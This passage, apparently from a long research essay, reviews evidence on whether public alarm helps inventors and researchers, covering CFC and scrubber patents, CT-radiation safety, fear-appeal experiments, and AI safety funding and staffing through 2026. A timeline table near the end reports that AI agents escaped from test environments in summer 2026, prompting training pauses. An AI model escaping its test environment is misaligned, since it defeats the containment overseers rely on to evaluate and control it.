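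Monthly patent counts rose gradually for years after the treaty, which does not fit this account. If competitors had been racing to patent finished inventions, the counts would have jumped within months. Companies would also have had difficulty keeping their inventions secret, because they cannot show that a solvent cleans circuit boards without involving the electronics firms that would use it.

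Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and its competitor Allied filed some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never patented one before, and these newcomers filed 43 per cent of the patents. It is very unlikely that all of them had finished their work before the treaty.

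### What the treaty estimate leaves out

The comparison captures the combined effect of everything after 1987 that affected CFC substitutes but not the other chemicals. This includes the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992, the national laws that put them into effect, and the March 1988 report of ozone loss over the northern hemisphere. Patents became significantly more numerous in 1989, which fits either the treaty or the 1988 report. The gradual rise and the evidence from industrial substitutes favour the treaty as the explanation, but they do not separate its effect from that of the other events.

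A larger gap concerns the origin of the treaty. Suppose that a warning raises the chance of a treaty from q₀ to q₁, and that the treaty adds 84 patents a year. Through this route, the warning adds on average

(q₁ − q₀) × 84 patents a year

If the warning raises the chance of a treaty from 10 to 80 per cent, it is responsible for about 59 of the 84. If governments would have signed anyway, it is responsible for none. Dugoua estimates the effect of the treaty but not q₀ or q₁, which cannot be estimated from patent counts.

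q₀ must have been close to zero for Molina and Rowland's finding, since governments do not ban a chemical that nobody suspects. This is much less certain for the public campaign, because the ozone hole might have led to a treaty anyway. Dugoua's results are all consistent with the campaign having been either decisive or irrelevant.

### Inventors who expected a law

Studies of power-station scrubbers suggest that inventors sometimes respond before a rule exists. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted American patents on sulphur control over more than a century. They had no comparison group, but they searched unusually carefully for the right patents, starting with an interview with the examiner who handled them. They estimated that an earlier study of environmental technology had missed almost 94 per cent of the patents in this field.

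Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four of these patents a year, even though the federal government had been funding research since 1955. After Congress called for national air-quality standards in 1970, they filed at least 76 a year. London power stations had used scrubbers as early as 1926, but American power stations had only three commercial units running in 1971.

Taylor and colleagues then tested which factors were most closely correlated with the number of patents each year. Regulation accounted for between 39 and 73 per cent of the variation, depending on which patents they included. Public research spending accounted for about 4 per cent.

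The gap is large, but it probably makes public research look less important than it is. Taylor and colleagues had to judge which years each rule influenced inventors, which gives regulation a better chance of fitting the data. Public research can also be valuable without leading to many patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a Tennessee Valley Authority power station in Kentucky, and Taylor and colleagues call this test facility key to the scrubbers used around the world today. Their results are weaker evidence against government research funding than for the view that research money achieves little commercially without a market.

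One of the highest peaks in patenting came in 1988, when no new law had passed. Concern about acid rain had led members of Congress to introduce a series of bills, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors expected one to pass. The EPA also expected a law, and shifted its research towards cheaper "dry" scrubbers that companies could add to old power stations.

In this case, alarm seems to have helped solvers before it led to any rule, by making one look likely. It may also have brought together engineers from different organisations. At the main scrubber conference in the 1970s, only 20 per cent of co-author links joined people from different kinds of organisation, such as an electricity company and a university. The share rose substantially in the 1980s. Taylor and colleagues attribute the rise to a strict standard set in 1979 and to the growing political importance of acid rain.

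But the inventors had guessed wrong about the law. Under the 1990 sulphur cap, many companies bought low-sulphur coal, and the large market for dry scrubbers never appeared. People working on a problem can infer from alarm that some rule is coming without knowing which remedy it will favour, so some of their work may be wasted.

### Cheaper scrubbers or cleaner air

Trading in sulphur allowances did not increase the number of scrubber patents. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, found that patenting was higher before the 1990 law than after it, and that the purpose of the inventions changed.

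Under the earlier rules, most new coal-fired power stations had to remove 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide. Removing 95 per cent earned them nothing, but a cheaper way of reaching 90 saved money. Under the 1990 law, every extra ton removed left a company with an allowance to sell or save. Popp compared 180 scrubbers that began operating between 1973 and 1997 with the stock of patents available when each was installed:

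| | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly operating cost saved per scrubber by one patent, four years later | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| Increase in sulphur removal from one year's patents, four years later | About 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |

The earlier patents did almost nothing to make the air cleaner, but they still saved money. Popp estimates that each saved the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, while companies spent an average of about $1.5 million on research for every American patent.

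Taylor and colleagues give less credit to the 1990 law, since the best scrubbers were already removing 95 per cent of the sulphur by 1989. Some of the improvement that Popp attributes to new patents may have come from companies finally buying what engineers already knew how to build. Popp tested for such a delay by assuming that inventions spread very slowly, and the result hardly changed. But only 26 of the scrubbers dated from after 1990, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

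### Alarm without a new law

In October 2009 US regulators warned hospitals that a medical centre in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain CT scans. CT scanners combine X-ray images from many angles, and a chest scan uses about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray. *The New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation over the next two years. In a 2010 survey, 25 per cent of patients believed that CT scans could increase the risk of cancer, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier survey.

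*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses these events to study how fear affects invention. It compares patents on radiation safety, such as shielding and dose control, with patents on other features of the same kinds of machine. After 2010, safety patents rose to about 3.4 a year in each category, about 110 per cent more than the 1.6 expected from the comparison group. The difference became statistically significant in 2013.

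The comparison group may have lost some patents because companies moved engineers to safety work. When Galasso and Luo used different devices for comparison, such as ultrasound machines or artificial joints, the estimates were smaller but still between 36 and 87 per cent.

Congress held a hearing but passed no law, so this is the best evidence among these studies that alarm itself can speed up a technical remedy. There was some regulatory pressure, since officials took longer to approve radiation devices after the news and wrote to manufacturers suggesting improvements. But hospitals' behaviour suggests that fear also played a part, since they carried out fewer high-radiation scans and became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners.

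Manufacturers added warnings about high doses and revived a way of constructing images that the industry had shelved long before. The method needed much less radiation, but it was slower and the images were not as good. Radiologists had wanted the best possible picture, but now more of them would accept one that was good enough.

Scanners differ from refrigerators in who bears the risk. A patient who fears radiation benefits directly from a safer scanner, so a hospital has a reason to buy one. Someone who buys a refrigerator without CFCs pays the full extra cost but gets almost none of the benefit, because the ozone layer protects everyone. Alarm about scanners therefore raised V, the value of the market in the investment rule, without a law. When everyone shares a danger, alarm usually has to lead to government action before it raises V. The scanner news also reported real accidents with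 identifiable victims, which may be more persuasive than a forecast.

Fear can reduce invention too. Galasso and Luo's model predicts that fear will shift investment from riskier products to safer ones. Total investment will probably rise if engineers can still make a product much safer, and will probably fall if the product is already about as safe as anyone can make it.

In an earlier study of medical implants, they had found that invention fell sharply. American companies that supplied polymers for implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued, so they restricted sales, and implant designers could no longer easily get materials. The suppliers feared lawsuits rather than the implants, but the case shows how a scare can hurt people solving a problem by affecting the companies they depend on.

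### News coverage and investors

Other recent studies compare many companies. In *Local media sentiment towards pollution and its effect on corporate green innovation*, He, Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed official provincial newspapers in China from 2007 to 2018. When these newspapers were more negative about pollution, companies produced more green patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. The effect was stronger where local penalties for polluting were weaker. Bad publicity may therefore partly replace regulation, although managers may reasonably expect officials to act on criticism in these newspapers, since they are Communist Party publications.

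*Green media coverage and corporate green innovation* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also links environmental news to more green innovation, and finds that coverage strengthens the effect of government and public pressure. In this study, news seems to work alongside other kinds of pressure, much as it did when Congress was considering bills on acid rain.

Favourable coverage can also be associated with more invention. *Positive Press, Greener Progress*, a study of Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022, finds that companies with more favourable news about their environmental and social record tend to have more energy technology patents, mainly because they can raise money more easily. Companies with good prospects may attract both favourable news and investors, so it is hard to tell how much the news contributes. The study is still relevant because people working on solutions need finance,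 and investors may prefer good news.

Evidence is mixed on whether investors reward solvers more when the public is worried. *Climate Patents and Financial Markets* (Hege, Pouget and Zhang, 2025) finds that companies' shares do better in the 12 months after they receive a climate patent, and that the gain is larger when attention to climate change is high. The study relies on differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make getting a patent partly a matter of luck. *Does Green Innovation Increase Shareholder Wealth?* (Andriosopoulos, Czarnowski and Marshall, 2023) finds no gain from green patents, whatever the level of concern about climate change.

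The disagreement may partly reflect what each study counts as green, because Hege and colleagues also find no reward for green patents unrelated to climate. Their result is somewhat more convincing as evidence of cause and effect because it relies on differences in how lenient patent examiners are. But a higher share price is only an incentive to invent, and neither study measures how much additional research public worry causes.

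### The price of changing a scientist's subject

Most of these studies concern companies, which can assign their staff to a new problem. University scientists mostly choose their own subjects, so a government that responds to alarm has to persuade them to work on the problem. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how scientists react when NIH, the US medical research funder, sets aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for a particular topic.

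According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists applied for funding mainly when the topic was already close to their own work, and the size of the fund mattered much less. Being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

From these choices, Myers worked out how much money would compensate a scientist for changing direction. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), an article about the research, he puts this at roughly $4 million in expected funding for a project that differs by 30 per cent from the scientist's earlier work. No common NIH grant is that large. According to an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), even a fairly small change of direction required four times the usual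 funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more papers, and more of their work was on the topic NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. A single round of grants during a scare may therefore increase publications for a few years without creating a lasting field.

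The case for targeted grants is stronger than these costs suggest. Myers finds that they may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than offset the expense. Funders might also get more for their money by paying scientists directly to change subject, for example by funding a year spent learning new methods, though Myers knew of no grant that did this.

Some scientists also change topics for less than $4 million. Changes of 30 per cent are common in Myers's data, although the usual grants are too small to pay for them, so scientists who make them must have other reasons. Some may be curious or see better career prospects, and others may be worried about the problem they are moving to. Researchers cannot distinguish between these motives using records of grants and publications.

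## Experiments on alarming messages

In experiments, researchers choose at random who reads a warning, so they can separate the effect of fear from people's other motives, which they cannot do with patent counts or grant records. But most participants spend an hour or less on the task, and researchers seldom contact them again. The results therefore cover opinions, intentions and small acts, such as signing a petition, but not careers or budgets.

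### Fear with and without advice

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Most of the messages concerned health. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the more frightening message was closer to the recommendation than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

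| | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| With advice about what people can do | 0.43 |
| Without such advice | 0.21 |
| Recommending a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommending a repeated act, such as exercise | 0.21 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues define advice as a statement that people are able to do what the message recommends, or that doing it will work. Fear appeals had some effect without advice but about twice as much with it. The two averages come largely from different experiments, so messages with advice may have been better in other ways too. But some experiments varied the advice directly. In one with 555 people, fear had no effect without advice (−0.01) and a strong effect with it (0.81). Ehrlich gave the opposite of such advice when he claimed that no crash programme could prevent famine.

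Very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones in 21 samples where researchers compared the two. Alarming messages changed feelings more than anything else. Fear rose by one standard deviation in the 71 samples where researchers measured it.

These results are only a rough guide to whether alarm helps solvers. Researchers measured the outcome on the same day in about four-fifths of the samples, and only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. A research career also resembles a repeated act much more than a single one.

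Evidence on behaviour can be very limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Psychologists still disagree about fear appeals in general. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics argue that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for conditions in which fear appeals backfire and found none, though some experiments they reviewed had negative results.

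### Sharing a message and planting a tree

The largest experiment on climate messages found that a gloomy message could encourage people to talk about climate change but discourage them from working to address it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage.

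Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

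The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach. But it reduced the number of trees people earned. Among people who doubted climate change, it also reduced support for climate policies.

One explanation is that the participants ran out of patience. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and some of them were not gloomy, such as writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, but the gloomy message did not.

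People may also have felt that a few trees would make no difference to such a large problem. The investment rule applies here too, with the problem's importance in place of earnings. In an invented example, a warning raises the importance from 10 to 15 but halves the chance that an effort will help, from 0.4 to 0.2. The effort's value falls from 4 to 3, so a person who acts only when that value is above 3.5 will stop. The same person may still share the warning, because sharing takes a few seconds and expresses worry even if nothing can be done.

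A third possibility is that agreeing to share the fact made people feel they had already done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because people who were willing to share also tended to plant more trees. But that is weak evidence, since people who care a lot about the climate would probably do more of both.

Time probably explains much of the drop, and the experiment cannot show how much was due to futility. About half of the participants completed all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more. Still, the number of people who wanted to share the gloomy message was a very misleading guide to its effect on work. In a linked experiment, neither academics nor the public could accurately predict how the messages would affect tree planting.

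Later experiments suggest that the choice of message matters, but that emotional messages don't always lead to action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read a letter from an imagined future person or from their own future child. Neither letter significantly increased support for climate policy or donations to a reforestation charity, compared with a factual climate report. The factual report may have had some effect itself, so this was a harder test than a comparison with a literary passage. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compares many approaches, some of which led people to act, but telling people their carbon footprint did not.

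### Worrying about extinction and about present harms

Critics of AI risk advocacy often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, warnings about extinction would hinder the people working on those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and methods they recorded before collecting data. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, first with 3,000 people in the United States, then with 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and finally with 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news headlines and opening passages about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.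 Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjusting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

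This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. But a person can rate both dangers highly, while a funder cannot spend the same dollar on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" present ones.

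The argument that warnings distract mostly concerns institutions. In the *Noema* magazine essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and that researchers and funders also have limits. People pay attention to what others pay attention to, so a whole society can end up focusing on one danger. They thought making extinction a global priority would necessarily take attention and money from problems such as surveillance, job losses and biased systems.

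They also worried that remedies for one danger could hinder remedies for the other. For example, rules against publishing AI models might make it harder for a rogue system to emerge, but could also protect monopolies and make AI companies less transparent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise argues for addressing more urgent harms first, especially while research funding is tight.

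Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue AI could also draw policymakers' attention to AI safety in general. The total budget for work on AI risks might then grow enough to benefit both groups. Determining which effect is larger requires evidence as well as logic.

### Laws and grants in 2023

Warnings about extinction became much more prominent in the spring of 2023, when well-known researchers signed open letters about it. If these warnings were drawing attention away from present harms, the effect should have begun to appear in laws and grants. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence of distraction, since three of its four discussions of risks dealt with extreme dangers. Its organisers said other international bodies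 and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two groups that work on AI's present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on these harms.

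Google search data also give little support to the idea that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Between January 2022 and late 2023, searches for most present harms and the people working on them did not clearly fall when searches for existential risk rose. Searches for copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by a similar amount.

These figures make it very unlikely that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence that the warnings didn't reduce it at all. ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more prominent, so these groups might have gained even more without the warnings about extinction. Foundations can also take many months to decide on a grant, so some of the 2023 grants may reflect decisions they had largely made before the warnings.

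### From concern to action on AI

AI warnings can change what people say they believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that 97 people who read articles about catastrophic dangers changed their views substantially, while describing AI in human terms had little or no effect on readers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk at Harvard University. These people had chosen to attend, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

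Advocates disagree about whether such concern leads to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most. They also point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news reports in August 2025 about suicides linked to AI. Several of these researchers work for advocacy organisations, but the result is inconvenient for campaigners who have relied on warnings of extinction.

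Their explanation is less convincing than the result. They draw on terror management theory to argue that reminders of death make people defensive, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from that theory and found no support for them. A simpler explanation is that most people can imagine losing a job and have some idea what they would want a politician to do about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people already working on AI safety are unusual in that early warnings of mortal danger did move them to act. If they are right, the public's average reaction is a poor guide to how well a message recruits people to the field. A message that bores 999 people but persuades one talented engineer to work on alignment may help solvers more than a message that slightly raises everyone's concern. An ordinary experiment with a thousand people would almost certainly fail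 to detect that effect.

The experiment that comes closest to testing warnings on people who might solve the problem is very small. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four texts. Three were warnings, including Bill Joy's essay, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Field found no clear change in their views. But only 111 people took part, about 28 per text, and only a tenth of those invited replied. A simple comparison between two texts would need nearly 190 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average fear appeal's.

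### An experiment on future researchers

No published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about AI increase support for funding safety research, donations to safety work or the number of people who choose it as a career. Researchers could run one with computer science students. Some would read a neutral description of AI and others a warning. Half of each group would also read about specific unsolved problems in alignment research and how to start working on them, which would separate the effect of alarm from the effect of advice. All the texts should take the same time to read, to avoid the problem with the tree-planting task.

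Experiments could start by measuring small but real acts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot and could then sign a real petition, donate part of their payment or raise three pence for an organisation with each click. An experiment on alarming messages could give students the chance to donate to a safety laboratory or spend an unpaid hour on a technical problem.

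The students' career choices would matter more. Suppose that 2 per cent of students who read neutral texts apply for safety work within a year, and that a warning raises this to 3 per cent. Researchers would need about 3,800 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Universities and training programmes could reach that many by randomly varying the emails they already send. Researchers would also have to count applications for capabilities research, because a warning that sent one extra student into safety and two into making AI more powerful would look like a success if they counted only safety applicants.

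Budgets are harder to study with experiments because a country has only one legislature. Researchers could send briefings to a random selection of legislators and compare their later funding proposals with those of their colleagues. But legislators talk to one another, so an alarming briefing might also reach the comparison group.

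## AI risk warnings: what happened to money, institutions and researchers

There are no experiments on how AI risk warnings affect careers and budgets, so the evidence has to come from grant records, company documents and headcounts. Because AI's rapid progress would have drawn some money and people into safety work even without the warnings, the table notes whether any document gives the warning as a reason for what followed.

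| Date | Warning or event | What followed | Does a document connect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Elon Musk gives $10 million for safety research in January 2015 | Partly. Musk praised the book, but cited AI researchers when he announced the gift |
| 2015 | Sam Altman and Musk worry that Google will build advanced AI first | They help to found OpenAI | Yes, in emails from the time |
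| Spring 2023 | Researchers sign open letters about a pause and about extinction | Britain holds a summit and opens a safety institute in November | Partly. The government had already planned a taskforce on AI |
| 2024–26 | Warnings multiply while AI improves quickly | The largest safety funder's yearly commitments rise from $168 million to more than $1 billion | No. The funder mainly cites AI's progress |
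| July 2026 | AI company employees ask for tools to slow development | OpenAI offers to help develop them | Yes, in OpenAI's statement |
| Summer 2026 | AI agents escape from test environments | OpenAI pauses some training twice | Yes, but to the escapes more than to any warning |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a joint slowdown | Customers sue four AI companies | Yes, in the complaint |

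### A $10 million gift

Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that led to human extinction. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, recommended the book on Twitter that August. The following January he attended a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and then gave $10 million to its organiser, the Future of Life Institute, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

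The book was part of Musk's motivation, but he gave a different reason in the announcement of his gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, referring to an open letter that asked for more research, not a halt to development (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Musk was also an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015), so he had probably heard the warnings from several people.

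Nearly 300 teams applied for the money, and 37 projects won grants. *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes this as the first grant programme explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million because it thought Musk's money alone would leave out too many good proposals. It considered it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found funding elsewhere, but doubted that most would. Few funders record such an estimate at the time, and this one supports the view that the gift produced extra research.

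The programme was less successful at reaching the researchers who were then making the fastest progress. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite strong proposals, perhaps because the grants were small relative to the work of applying. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. In 2014 almost all the work took place at two institutes, Bostrom's in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI was co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about superintelligent machines for years. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. If grant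 winners spent 37 per cent of their grant money that year, as AI Impacts assumed, the grants paid for at most about $2.7 million of work, while total spending grew by $3.3 million from 2015.

Safety organisations did very little public campaigning in this period. AI Impacts says they were "stepping carefully" because they feared framing the subject badly. The first burst of growth therefore came from persuading Musk, a very rich man, and some academics. Musk's remarks made headlines, but most of the public had no part in the growth.

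### After the letters of 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 experts signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research, according to Fortune (2023). The leading companies continued this research. In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, intended as much to build up British AI as to make it safe. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor, as chair. He had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April warning about a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November. The warnings about AI risk probably did not create the original budget, but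 they seem to have helped direct the money towards safety.

The UK AI Security Institute at first concentrated on testing companies' models. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme for alignment research, with just over £15 million. It has since announced the first 60 grants and another £12 million, which brings the total to £27 million. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic are among the backers. Canada's contribution is smaller, at $1 million for four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

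Private money was also slow to arrive, according to figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In October 2023, an industry body for the leading AI companies set up a safety fund of "$10 million+". The fund has named no new grant winners in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Another foundation once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money does not seem to have arrived.

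Alarm was at a peak in 2023, but much of the money for people working on solutions came two or three years later or not at all. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which catalogues 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds similar delays across the field. Money and research attention rarely rose together, and one tended to follow the other by years.

### More than a billion dollars in 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving and is now by far the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's table, which also counts some of its other grants, gives a slightly higher figure for 2025:

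| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The total overstates spending on alignment research because it includes policy work and training programmes, and counts some money twice when funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has not published a list of its safety grants. Some funders also support restrictions on AI. Tallinn's priorities, for example, include speed limits and off-switches as well as technical research.

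Even so, companies that build AI have far more to spend. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public, the Associated Press reported. That is more than 40 times what these funders expect to give all year. Anthropic will spend some of the money on things other than making AI more powerful, including its own alignment researchers, whom the table leaves out, but the two amounts would still be far apart after any plausible correction.

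Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving faster, and neither is a public warning. The first is that powerful AI may arrive sooner than its staff had expected. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants attributes this change of mind largely to rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using AI. The second is that new donors may soon appear, and safety organisations will need time to grow before they can use the money well.

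But earlier warnings helped determine who made these decisions. Disclosures from 2015 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) show that one of its analysts, Luke Muehlhauser, had been MIRI's executive director and another, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Bostrom's institute. Muehlhauser still works for the funder and this year helped recommend a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Without the early warnings, Coefficient Giving might well have reacted to the same technical progress with much less interest in safety.

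More recent warnings seem to have brought in few new large donors, at least until this summer. In July, an earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Some newer money followed in September, when Jan Beckers, a German investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. The next day Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, committed $5 million. Both announcements came about a week after a widely reported resignation from Anthropic. But Beckers had co-founded his foundation in 2023, and a commitment of that size usually takes longer than a week to prepare.

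Part of the extra money pays for higher salaries, as expected when the supply of researchers is inelastic. AI Impacts noticed this in 2016, when several leading safety researchers left non-profits for Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It warned that such a move could raise a researcher's cost about tenfold without raising their output by nearly as much. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to pay more "to compete for top talent", and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

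### Who joined, and why

About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 600 did in 2025. The number working on policy and other non-technical safety questions grew much faster, from about 100 to 500. These are rough estimates based on counting organisations and their staff. If they are approximately right, most of the people who joined the field in these years, when warnings were most prominent, went into non-technical work rather than developing technical solutions.

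Published safety research has grown faster than the number of full-time safety researchers. Leading machine-learning conferences had more than 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019, according to an automated classification. The conferences grew roughly fourfold, so the share of papers about safety rose more than 25-fold. Many people who write safety papers presumably also do other research. Companies also want chatbots that follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which gives researchers reasons unrelated to extinction to study safety.

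AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should give safety research more priority. The share who said "more" or "much more" rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022, and was 70 per cent in October 2023. The 2022 survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so almost all of the increase came before the open letters and months of news coverage that followed. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, which might have hidden a small change after 2022. In the earlier increase, researchers may have been responding to progress in their own field, to quieter discussion among specialists, or to both.

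These counts don't show why people joined, but some researchers have described what changed their minds. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had heard the warnings for years and played them down. He thought any catastrophic risk was remote and somebody else would fix it in time. He writes in the publication *Transformer* (Bengio, 2026) that ChatGPT changed his mind because it showed that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier. The warnings had not persuaded him on their own, but having heard them may have helped him see what ChatGPT implied.

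Other researchers acted before they had seen such a system. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has worked on these problems for almost a decade. His former colleague Joe Benton says he started "long before there was money to be made from LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Pay cannot explain his choice, though intellectual curiosity might.

Training programmes and small grants now make it easier to join the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 1,276 grants worth about $9 million, almost all in 2026. Its grants for people changing careers usually range from $20,000 to $200,000, far below the roughly $4 million in expected funding that Myers estimated an established medical scientist would need to switch. Many of BlueDot's applicants are probably younger and have less to give up, but grants this small are likely to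 work mainly for people who already want to switch.

### Building it before Google

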